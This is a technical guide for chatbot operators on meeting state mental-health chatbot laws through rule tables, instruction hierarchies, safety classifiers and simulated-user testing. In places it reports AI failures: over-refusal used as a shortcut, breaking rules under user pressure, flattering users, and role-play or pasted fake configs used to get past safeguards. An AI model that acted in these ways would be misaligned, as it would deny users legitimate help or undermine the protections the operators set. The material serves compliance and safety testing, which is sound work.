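| Washington | Anyone | January 1, 2027 | Give an AI notice at the start and every three hours | Code |
| Washington | Anyone | January 1, 2027 | Do not claim to be human | System prompt and output check |
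| Washington | Anyone | January 1, 2027 | Detect suicide and self-harm risk and refer the user to help | Crisis classifier, then code |
| Washington | Known minors | January 1, 2027 | Give the notice hourly; avoid manipulative engagement | Code for the notice; system prompt and output check for the rest |
| All states | Anyone | Operator's choice | Do not claim to be a therapist | System prompt and output check |

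These entries contain legal judgments as well as facts. The Illinois act does not mention the coach, so someone had to decide that an app for managing anxiety counts as therapy. A general-purpose chatbot would probably have no Illinois row. Each row should therefore also record the section of the statute, the exact instruction or policy text, the lawyer who approved it and the date of the next review.

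### Which part should carry out each duty

Ordinary code should run the timers, show the notices and block the sign-ups. These duties depend on facts the software already has, such as the time of the last notice, and don't require interpreting language.

Language models are much worse at such rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that reads rules in plain English and decides whether a chatbot has broken them. On the paper's own test, the largest version was wrong in 1.4% of cases about industry-specific rules, but in 53.4% of cases that required counting, such as transferring a user to staff once they had said "representative" four times, and in 60.7% of cases about rules with several clauses. Washington's notice rule involves both difficulties, because it requires tracking the time between notices, and that interval depends on what the operator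 knows about the user's age. Code can also contain mistakes, but it repeats them consistently, so a test with a simulated clock should find them.

Operators should also handle duties about data outside the model. A system prompt can't prevent an operator from selling a Utah user's messages, because that depends on who can export them from the operator's database.

A chatbot can break the rule "Do not imply you are a therapist" in too many ways to list. A word filter would catch "I am a licensed psychologist" but miss "in my years of practice". The operator needs to instruct the model to follow the rule, which prevents most violations, and then check the output for the rest.

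The check can also make the opposite mistake and flag an honest reply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find violations of written rules in 1,000 conversations. A common error was matching a keyword without checking who said it or whether the sentence denied it. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes attributed views to the chatbot that it had only quoted or rejected. A checker with this fault could flag "I'm not a therapist", which the user in Seattle should see. The policy text should include that sentence as an example of a permitted reply.

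Washington's ban on manipulative engagement with minors also needs both an instruction and a check. The banned practices include "excessive praise" designed to foster emotional attachment, and a classifier can judge that only if it is given examples of both ordinary encouragement and excessive praise. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for a classifier. An operator could start from these but would still have to compare them with Washington's list item by item.

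### Judging one supportive reply in Illinois and Nevada

"Do not provide therapy" is the hardest duty to hand to a model, because a statute may define therapy by the purpose of the service and not by the words in a reply. Consider a user who writes that since her divorce she cannot sleep and her chest tightens every night. The chatbot answers:

> That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that nights are the hardest. When your chest tightens, you could try breathing out for longer than you breathe in for a couple of minutes. If it keeps happening, a doctor or therapist can help you find out what's causing it.

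The first sentence offers the kind of empathy that Illinois law counts as therapeutic communication. The second resembles another of the Illinois General Assembly's examples, guidance designed to achieve mental health outcomes. But the definition of therapeutic communication restricts only licensed professionals, so for everyone else, whether the law applies depends on the purpose of the service.

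Nevada's programming test depends on what the service would count as if a person provided it. A friend who gave this answer would not be practising psychology, but a counsellor who gave it while treating someone for panic disorder might be. The answer also contains no claim to professional status, though adding "we'll continue your treatment tomorrow" could imply one.

| Where the reply appears | Illinois | Nevada |
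|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Probably lawful, because the service has another purpose | Probably lawful, because nobody programmed it to give care |
| Anxiety coach | Probably unlawful, because the service exists to improve mental health | Unlawful if its instructions tell it to treat or prevent a disorder |
| App that a therapist uses to talk to clients | Unlawful, because AI is communicating therapeutically with clients | Unlawful, because the therapist is using AI in direct care |

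The reply is identical in every row, so a classifier that sees only the reply cannot give the right answer. The operator's lawyers have to classify the product first and record the result in the rule table.

For a general-purpose chatbot, the operator can then write narrower rules that a classifier can apply to text. These might bar the chatbot from concluding that the user has a particular disorder, setting out a course of treatment or advising a change in medication. The statutes don't contain this list, and parts of it may be stricter than the law requires. The operator should make clear that the chatbot may still explain, for example, what panic disorder is.

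### Training a model to put the operator's rules first

The system prompt works only if the model follows it even when a user asks for something that conflicts. So developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's rules and the operator's instructions above the user's requests. Text that the model retrieves from websites or tools ranks below the user's requests.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between such instructions while another process kept generating new attempts to fool it. The share of conflicts the model resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests. The researchers warn that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut, because refusing rarely breaks a rule. A mental health chatbot that did this would follow "do not claim to be a therapist" by refusing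 to talk about distress at all.

The hierarchy also has to put state duties at the highest level the operator controls, even when they apply to only some users. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the developer's system prompt from settings for each user, and both from the user's messages. Because state duties vary by user, an engineer might put them with the user settings, which rank below the system prompt. If the system prompt then told a companion to stay in character as a human, the model would have reason to follow it over Washington's rule.

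#### Models trained to take a safety policy as input

Teaching a model to rank instructions does not teach it to interpret them. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to read a safety config, a description of what is and isn't allowed that is placed at the start of the system prompt. For example, a config might let a game studio's chatbot describe fights but not severed limbs.

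The team paired each training question with several configs, so that the same question was acceptable under some and not others. It then scored possible answers, taking a few points off for risky content the config permitted, more for failing to address the question, and the most for content the config forbade. The model learned to prefer the higher-scoring answers, so training rewarded it for being as helpful as the config allowed.

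For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of replies that were helpful and within the config rose from 23.7% to 52.0% on kinds of config it had seen in training. The share that were helpful but broke the config also rose, from 2.0% to 5.2%. Having the model check its own replies and replace bad ones with refusals cut the share that were helpful but broke the config to 3.0%, but it also cut the share that were helpful and within it to 45.5%. The model had most trouble with requests that were only partly allowed. These are common in this field, such as when a user asks in one message what panic attacks are and whether she has panic disorder.

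These were 2024 models, and current ones follow long instructions much better. The method is still useful to a developer that serves many operators, but a start-up that uses another company's model usually cannot train it this way. It can still adopt the design's rule that only authorised staff write configs and the model's provider reviews them before users reach the chatbot. Otherwise a user could paste in text that looks like a config and switch off the protections.

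### Classifiers that read the written rule

A traditional safety classifier learns a rule indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so its developers have to relabel examples and retrain it when the rule changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes a written policy along with the text to judge, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Operators can download the model and run it on their own servers, so users' messages about their mental health need not go to another company. DynaGuard works in a similar way and can also explain how the text broke the policy. When Hoover and colleagues passed those explanations to a small chatbot and let it try again, the chatbot's accuracy at following instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

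A statute has to be rewritten as a policy that a classifier can apply. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions for the answer format, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and borderline examples. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, and warns against vague terms such as "usually". Accuracy falls slightly with each policy added to the same prompt, so pasting in the laws of 18 states would make the classifier less accurate as well as slower.

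Exceptions cause more trouble than length. In Zhang and colleagues' *SafePyramid* tests, GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of violations in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked them. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked context that ruled it out. Stronger models have appeared since, but statutes contain many such clauses, so the rule table should settle as many as possible before the classifier runs. For example, "Hourly if the operator knows the user is a minor, otherwise every three hours" becomes a single number once the software has looked up the user's age.

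Organising the rules first helped smaller classifiers most. *SafePyramid* reports that the average score of the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 23.6% to 52.4% when the model was given one rule at a time with its relevant exceptions. The disadvantage is that a policy of 29 rules needs 29 checks. The coach in Washington might need only four or five, because code handles the other duties.

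OpenAI found that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. Signs of suicide risk look much the same in Oregon and Hawaii, so a traditional classifier suits crisis detection. A classifier that reads its policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is more useful for rules that differ between states or change every few months.

### What the checks cost in time and money

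The output check delays the reply because the user cannot see a draft until the check finishes. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) timed several classifiers on the same hardware, one sample at a time. The table also includes a figure from separate tests in *Jev-Guard* (2026), so the comparison with it is only approximate.

| Classifier | How it reaches a verdict | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 4-billion-parameter version | Answers directly | 0.23 seconds |
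| Jev-Guard | Finds the applicable policy in a tree, then answers | 0.24 seconds |
| LPG | Reasons in hidden numerical states, then names the broken rule | 0.75 seconds |
| DynaGuard, 8-billion-parameter version | Answers directly | 1.3 seconds |
| GuardReasoner, 8-billion-parameter version | Writes out its reasoning first | 4.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general-purpose model | Writes out its reasoning first | 8.4 seconds |

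A quarter of a second is barely noticeable in a text chat. With the slowest classifier, if a draft failed once, the user would wait almost 17 seconds for the checks, plus the time to write a second draft. If an operator used the fastest classifier to check five rules separately, running the checks one after another would add more than a second. Running them at the same time would keep the delay near a quarter of a second but still use about five times as much computing as a single check.

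Jev-Guard resembles the rule table because it first selects a policy from an editable tree, and it picked the right branch about 93% of the time. A model has to make that choice when the right policy depends on what the text is about. The user's state and age group and the current date are already known, so code can use them to select the policy without the roughly 7% error rate.

OpenAI reduces the computing its own reasoning classifier needs by running a small, fast classifier first and passing on only the messages that might matter. In some product launches, safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computing. The company also sometimes runs the reasoning classifier while the user is already reading the response, and intervenes if it finds a problem. That could suit a rule on excessive praise, where one lapse does little damage. It would be a bad choice for instructions on self-harm,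 because the user would have seen them before the check finished.

Written reasoning is slow, but it gives the operator a record to show a regulator. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a classifier that reasons in hidden states and reconstructs a readable explanation only on request. An operator could generate the explanation when a user complains and skip that step for every other message.

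Either kind of explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. *ConsisGuard* (2026) cites research in which models' stated reasons were inconsistent with their decisions or composed after the fact. A log should therefore record what the software did, including the rule version it applied, the verdict and the notice it displayed. The classifier's explanation can help staff find mistakes, but it does not prove why the system acted.

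### How the rules stop working

#### Long conversations

Chatbots can follow their instructions less closely as a conversation grows. In a 2024 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that two chatbots drifted significantly from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. They linked this to the models giving the prompt less weight as more text followed it. Those models are now obsolete, but companion conversations can run to hundreds of messages. Software that trims old messages to save money can also cut the instructions by mistake.

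The pseudocode reduces the problem by rebuilding the prompt for every message. An operator can also repeat the legal instructions just before the newest message. The output check adds protection because it starts afresh each time and does not depend on the model's memory.

Checking one reply at a time can miss that thirty replies, each with a harmless breathing tip, may together amount to a course of treatment. To catch this, the operator has to review longer stretches of conversation, perhaps overnight. It should first test the classifier on conversations of that length, since the longest in DynaGuard's test had only 13 turns.

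#### Role-play

A user may ask a companion chatbot to play Dr Maya, a psychologist who has treated the user for years. If the model ranks the operator's rule above the user's request, it can decline the title and keep talking with her. But users also hide requests inside stories, and a model trained to tell stories well may treat the claim to be a professional as part of the plot. LPG addresses this by working out what the user wants before considering which rules apply.

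The output check has to distinguish a character's line in a short story from the chatbot's statement about itself. If it treats both as violations, users cannot write fiction about therapists. Where people create their own characters, code can send names that contain "Dr" or "therapist" for review. This will not catch every case, because a character called Maya can claim a licence in her first reply.

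#### Rules from one state affecting another

Deleting a rule from a classifier's instructions does not always remove the rule's effect. Li, Zhao and Xiao took examples that broke a written rule, deleted only that rule and ran the classifiers again, so that the right verdict became "safe". The larger DynaGuard changed its verdict in 36% of cases. A small general-purpose model did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The classifiers were evidently relying in part on what they had learned about bad content in training.

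An operator might therefore delete a ban on exercise plans for its Utah users and find that the check still blocks those plans. Changing the order of the rules also lowered the larger DynaGuard model's accuracy, from about 82% to 74%, so adding Vermont's rule at the top of a list could change verdicts under rules that nobody had edited.

*SingGuard* (2026) addresses this by training its classifier on the same content under different policies, relabelled for each one. A simpler way for operators to reduce the risk is to send the classifier only the rules for the user's state. They should also avoid retraining the chatbot itself to refuse whatever Illinois forbids, because it would then refuse the same things in Utah.

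#### Memory carried across a move

Suppose a user starts a six-week exercise plan in Salt Lake City and flies to Chicago in the third week. The operator keeps general conversation available in Illinois and switches off only the exercises. If the stored conversation still contains the plan, the model may continue it, following the pattern of the earlier messages. The software needs to leave the plan out of the model's context as well as remove it from the menu.

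The chatbot can also make the opposite error when she returns home to Utah. If it saved a note that it "cannot do exercises with this user", it may keep refusing to do them there. Memory should hold facts about the user, and the software should work out the duties afresh from the rule table.

Hiding information is better than deleting it when a restriction may be temporary. For example, New York limits what a chatbot may use from a minor's earlier sessions. If a teenager from New Jersey spends a weekend in New York, the chatbot should be able to use those sessions again when the teenager returns home. The timer for the next notice should also keep running when a user crosses a state border, rather than restart.

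#### Conflicting duties

Duties can conflict even within one state. After a Washington teenager mentions self-harm, the operator must refer them to help and may want to message them the next day to ask how they are. But Washington lists reminding a minor to return for emotional support as a manipulative technique. The operator can reduce the conflict by sending a message that refers the teenager to a crisis line or a trusted adult without inviting them back to the chatbot.

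OpenAI's guide advises stating which policy takes priority. An operator could sensibly rank crisis help first, so that a user in Illinois whose exercises are blocked still sees the lifeline. The statutes rarely rank their own duties, so lawyers have to approve the order. It is safer to resolve a known conflict in the rule table than to give the model two contradictory instructions.

#### Late legal updates

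With a written policy, an operator can respond to a new law in days without retraining anything, but can put a mistake into effect just as quickly. The summary at the top of the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) says the bill creates "rebuttable presumptions" for suppliers who follow its policy requirements, whereas the state's code provides an affirmative defence. Staff should fill in the rule table from the enacted text, because the two protections place the burden of proof differently and anyone working from the summary would have recorded the wrong one.

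Before a new row takes effect, the operator can run the revised policy on old conversations and have people read the cases where the verdict changed. OpenAI recommends such trials for finding definitions that are too broad. Retrieving real conversations about mental health raises privacy problems, so invented ones may be better for routine trials.

Rows also need an end date, because some duties lapse. California's requirement for break reminders for minors, for example, appears to lapse in January 2027. If nobody has checked a row by its review date, the software should alert staff but keep applying the rule, because dropping it automatically would remove a protection that no legislature had repealed.

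## Testing whether the rules hold in each state

An operator can test whether a chatbot follows each state's rules by running the same simulated conversations many times, changing only the user's state and age. No published audit appears to have done this for SB 243 or any other state chatbot law. But researchers have built most of the parts needed for one, including simulated users in distress, models that grade replies, and a test based on court rulings about unlicensed legal practice.

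### Changing only the state and the age

Suppose a user talks to a companion app for 70 minutes one evening in January 2027. Near the end, the user pastes in two opening sentences for an essay and asks which one the chatbot prefers. How the chatbot should behave depends on who the user is.

| Simulated user | Reminder after one hour | Reply about the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, adult | Not required | May give an opinion |
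| Washington, known to be 15 | Required | May give an opinion |
| New York, verified adult | Not required | May give an opinion |
| New York, known to be 15 | Not required | No personal opinion |
| Texas, adult | Not required | May give an opinion |

The tester then counts three errors separately:

- **Missed duty:** the 15-year-old in Washington gets no reminder.
- **Misplaced duty:** the chatbot applies New York's rule in Washington and withholds its opinion.
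- **Needless refusal:** the chatbot won't help the New York teenager with the essay at all.

A test that counted only missed duties would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused everything. *BMMS* (2026), a test of how well models follow written policies, leaves declined requests out of its compliance score and warns that refusing can therefore raise the score. If an operator applies one state's rule nationwide, the rule table should record that choice so the tester does not count it as an error.

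*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes similar swaps, changing the jurisdiction or the effective date while keeping the topic the same. A chatbot tester could run the same Washington conversation on December 31, 2026, and again the next day, when the state's new duties begin.

Encarnación and Metaxa asked chatbots six questions about abortion law, changing only the state (*Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*). ChatGPT wrongly said that New Jersey requires a 24-hour waiting period. The pilot used models that are now obsolete, and it tested what chatbots say about the law, not whether they obey it. But a chatbot that applied Illinois's ban in Utah would make much the same mistake.

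Testing a chatbot on similarly worded permitted and prohibited questions can reveal needless refusals. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) pairs each of its 300 company policies with five permitted questions, then edits each question just enough to make it prohibited. An operator could similarly pair "What is panic disorder?" with "Do I have panic disorder?"

Some test conversations should also involve several rules at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) found that 47.6% of 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots involved more than one policy, and that errors were about three times as common in those cases.

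#### Testing the product that people use

Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), the direct connection that developers use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the public website. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and adjusting the API's settings did not reliably remove the gap.

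A chatbot can be less safe through an API than on its developer's own website. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots directly answered 24.8% of the riskiest suicide-related questions through APIs but only 4.6% through the companies' own websites. A start-up that uses a model through an API therefore cannot assume that its app has the same protections as the developer's chatbot, and needs to test the finished app.

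Wang's team sent every request from one network to keep the comparison fair, but a test of state rules has to vary the network because the software locates users partly by IP address. The tester can run the conversations twice, first with the state set by hand and then on real devices in each state. Errors that appear only in the second run come from how the software locates users, not from how it applies the rules.

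### Simulated users and model graders

Asking people to act out thousands of crises would be slow and could distress them. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses language models instead. One model plays 100 invented users whose profiles clinicians helped write. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk.

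Another model grades each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help. The team recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns each for every invented user, and estimates that testing one company's chatbot would cost about $220.

VERA-MH works through the API and grades only the model's text. It ignores pop-ups and timers, so it cannot test a three-hour reminder. It could also fail a product that shows the 988 number beside the model's reply, even though the user would see the referral the law requires.

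#### Errors by the grader

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of VERA-MH against six clinicians, using 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main grading model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

The grading models were weaker at finding the worst replies than that average suggests. The four models identified between 77.4% and 84.9% of the clinicians' highly harmful ratings. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, since their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so an outside replication would be useful.

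Graders have a similar weakness with ordinary company rules. *CompliBench* (2026) found that most models were better at recognising compliant replies than at catching violations. A small model trained for the task did better than GPT-5, but its accuracy on whole conversations about airline service was only about 51%.

An operator can test how well its grader detects violations by planting known ones in test conversations. If the grader finds 80 of 100, the operator can estimate that it misses about 20% of real violations. Clinicians should read every crisis conversation that the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes. Lawyers can do the same for conversations graded on whether the chatbot claims to be a therapist.

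#### Errors by the simulated user

The simulated users in Bentley's study were less reliable than the grader. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and when they didn't match, clinicians usually rated the risk lower than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. A tester who relied on the written profile could fail a chatbot for missing a crisis that never appeared in the conversation. Labeling each conversation by what the simulated user wrote is safer.

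Comparing states is also difficult because a simulated user reacts to the chatbot, so two conversations diverge as soon as one state's version shows a notice. The tester can solve this by replaying the same history in each state's version up to the point being tested and comparing only the next reply. Unscripted conversations are still useful for finding problems that nobody anticipated.

The length of test conversations also matters. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users for up to 10 turns. Extending the conversations that ended early to 10 turns made almost no difference, but conversations with companion chatbots can be far longer. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that audits built on fixed crisis prompts miss how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable people over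 sustained use.

### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule with probability *p* in each conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If 3,000 conversations produce no failures, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With only 300 conversations and no failures, that limit rises to about 1%.

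Even with a failure limit of 0.1%, a service with 100,000 relevant conversations a day might break the rule 100 times daily and probably still be within the limit.

Testing five rules in each of 16 states to this standard would take 240,000 conversations (16 × 5 × 3,000). At about $1.10 per conversation, the rate implied by VERA-MH's estimate, that would cost roughly $264,000. Testing adults and minors separately would double the cost.

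An operator can reduce the number of test conversations. Timers need only a few tests around each deadline, because code behaves the same way each time. One conversation can also test several rules if it gives the chatbot a chance to break each one. Testing all five together would take 48,000 conversations.

Pooling states with identical instructions further reduces the number of test conversations needed, but it can hide a fault in one state. If the tester spreads 3,000 conversations over 16 states, each state gets about 188. If no conversation fails, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate in any one state is below about 1.6%.

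The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If 100 invented users each have 30 conversations, the test has 3,000 conversations, but whether one fails may depend mostly on the type of user. In the extreme case, where all 30 conversations with the same user succeed or fail together, the test contains only 100 independent results and the limit rises to about 3%. Adding new users then lowers the limit more than rerunning old ones. A grader that misses failures also raises the limit. If it catches 80% of them, the limit of 0.1% becomes 0.125%.

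Finding a difference between two states can take far fewer conversations. Suppose a tester runs the same 500 conversations in Utah and Washington under a rule that should work identically in both. Twelve conversations fail only in Washington, and two fail only in Utah. If the states were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven among those 14 would happen about 1.3% of the time, so the tester would have good reason to look for a fault in the Washington version.

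### How errors in location, age and the model combine

A chatbot can follow its instructions and still break the law because the software gave it the wrong state's instructions. Suppose the software gets the user's location right 95% of the time and the age group right 90% of the time, and the model follows the rules it is given in 98% of conversations. If the errors are independent, all three are right in about 84% of conversations (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98).

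| Duty | What has to be right | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every US user | Model | 98% |
| Differs by state | Location and model | 93% |
| Differs by state and age | Location, age and model | 84% |

Improving the model from 98% to 99.9% would raise the last figure only to 85%, while improving the age check from 90% to 95% would raise it to 88%. An operator that tests only the model could therefore spend most of its effort on the smallest source of error.

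The errors may not be independent. For example, a teenager who uses a VPN to hide their location may also lie about their age. With these three rates, the share of cases with no errors is between 83%, if the errors never overlap, and 90%, if they overlap as much as possible.

Some errors don't change the software's behaviour. If it mistakes an adult in Oregon for one in Washington, the user still gets a suicide referral. The software would therefore behave correctly for more than 84% of users, and only a test of the whole product can show how many more.

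### What published tests have measured

#### An audit of unlicensed legal practice

The closest precedent for testing chatbots against a licensing law comes from the legal profession. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) collected 65 court cases about people who had practised law without a licence. It rewrote the facts of each case as a request for help from the person affected, followed by two further requests, and used the judge's reasoning to write a marking guide. For example, a chatbot would pass if it explained how foreclosure generally works, but not if it told a homeowner which document to file.

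The team put the requests to 23 models, with and without the user's location, and collected 26,910 replies. It classified 58.4% of them as unauthorised legal practice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for one of Meta's older Llama models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models tended to have higher rates.

These figures measure how the models behave by default, not how often they would give legal advice if an operator told them not to. They are approximate, because the grading model's ratings matched the researchers' less closely (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the researchers' ratings matched each other's (0.78). It is also unsettled whether a chatbot can practise law at all. In a separate lawsuit, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, and Character.AI's maker could make a similar argument in Pennsylvania.

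Stating the user's location made 21 of the 23 models more likely to give legal advice, by a median of 4.4 percentage points. An operator that adds the user's state to the system prompt should therefore check whether this alone makes the chatbot more likely to diagnose or treat. The models also referred users to lawyers less often after the first reply, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. A chatbot that recommends a therapist at the start may likewise stop doing so as the conversation continues.

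The team compared conversations that stated a location with ones that didn't, but it didn't test the same case in different states. Its method would still work for testing compliance with restrictions on professional titles, because a transcript can show whether a chatbot claimed to be a psychologist. It would work less well for Illinois's therapy ban, which depends on the purpose of the service. Lawyers who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. A similar test of therapy chatbots should have clinicians judge the quality of the help separately from its legality.

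#### Suicide risk

VERA-MH's validation study offers a rough measure of how well chatbots meet a duty found in many state laws, to refer users to crisis services. The grader found that in 11 of the 90 conversations, the chatbot did not give a specific, valid, 24-hour crisis service. In half of the conversations, it did not properly check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro through APIs, so an operator's own software might have added the missing referrals.

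#### Following written rules under pressure

Models differ greatly in how well they follow a rule when a user pushes against it. In *BMMS*, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet complied with 59.2% and 57.7% of rules at every level of pressure. GPT-4o did so for 28.0% and Gemini Flash for 15.6%. This is a strict measure, because a model fails a rule if it lapses at any level.

A model can also break a rule that it can still recall. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) asked models to develop ideas within set limits while a simulated user pressed for changes. Gemini Flash-Lite failed to stay within the limits in 42.1% of runs after the first turn, 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth, although it could still recall them. GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21.1%.

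*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found a similar gap in medical conversations. GPT-4o detected the relevant guideline 82.65% of the time but followed it only 41.75% of the time. Asking a chatbot to recite Washington's rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

Several of these models are old, and none of the tests included an output check like the one in the previous section, so an operator can't use the published rates as estimates for its own product. The rates do suggest that the 98% in the illustration is not a safe assumption for a model under pressure without an output check, and that a test should continue well past the first reply.

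### California's audits and the records an operator needs

In California, outside auditors will examine some of this under SB 1119's child safety audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the law also lets children sue if a violation causes them actual harm, or lets a parent sue on the child's behalf. The protections start in July 2027, but an operator's first audit may not be due until 2029, so an operator that waits for the audit could be sued well before it.

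Two other California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised framework, including independent verification organisations, for auditing AI. Connecticut and Virginia already had such frameworks.

An auditor would need different kinds of evidence to check SB 1119's main duties. Account records can show that memory was off by default and that a child's session ended after an hour, but the auditor would need sample conversations to check whether the chatbot encouraged the child to rely on it for emotional support. A child safety audit also won't show whether an adult in New York gets a reminder or whether the software blocks a therapy app in Illinois.

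Besides the rule version and the notices, the operator's log should record the state and age group the software used and the versions of the model and system prompt. It should also record whether the app displayed each notice, since a server can send one that the user never sees. The log should show that the crisis classifier ran even when it found nothing, so that the operator can tell a conversation with no signs of crisis from one the classifier failed to check.

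Simulated conversations contain nobody's private information, so the operator can keep them much longer than logs from real users. An auditor can use them, with the grader's verdicts and the clinicians' corrections, to repeat the test.

If an operator doesn't mark the accounts of simulated users, they can corrupt its other records. Thousands of simulated crises would inflate the yearly count of referrals that California and other states require. The software must also prevent a simulated crisis from alerting a real crisis service.

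### Retesting after each change

Test results apply only to the version that the operator tested. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update after users complained that it validated them too much. Vecchione and colleagues quote the company's later admission that the problem "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern". A start-up's chatbot that used that model could have passed a test in March and flattered vulnerable users in April, even if the start-up had changed nothing.

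Developers might not announce such changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) concluded that OpenAI's models had probably begun refusing more material about abortion, although the company had announced no change in policy. When the researchers repeated their queries to check the result, the model refused one item in all 100 attempts and another in none. Testing each item once would not have shown how consistent the responses were.

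A new model can also behave differently because its developer intended it to. Escher's team found that Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic stopped listing legal advice as a hazard in the document that guides Claude's behaviour. The models differ in other ways, so the audit cannot prove that this change caused the increase. But a therapy operator that upgraded its model could see a similar increase in replies that resemble diagnosis or treatment.

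The operator should run the full test before switching models. For a small edit to the system prompt, 300 conversations might be enough to catch a serious fault, though not a rare one. New rows in the rule table and updates to the location database need their own checks. The operator can also run a few simulated users every day to detect unannounced changes.

Staff who test a chatbot repeatedly on the same conversations may adjust it until it passes those, without making it safer in others. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this problem with VERA-MH, whose invented users are public. An operator can limit the problem by hiding some invented users from the people who write the chatbot's prompts, and regularly replacing those hidden users.
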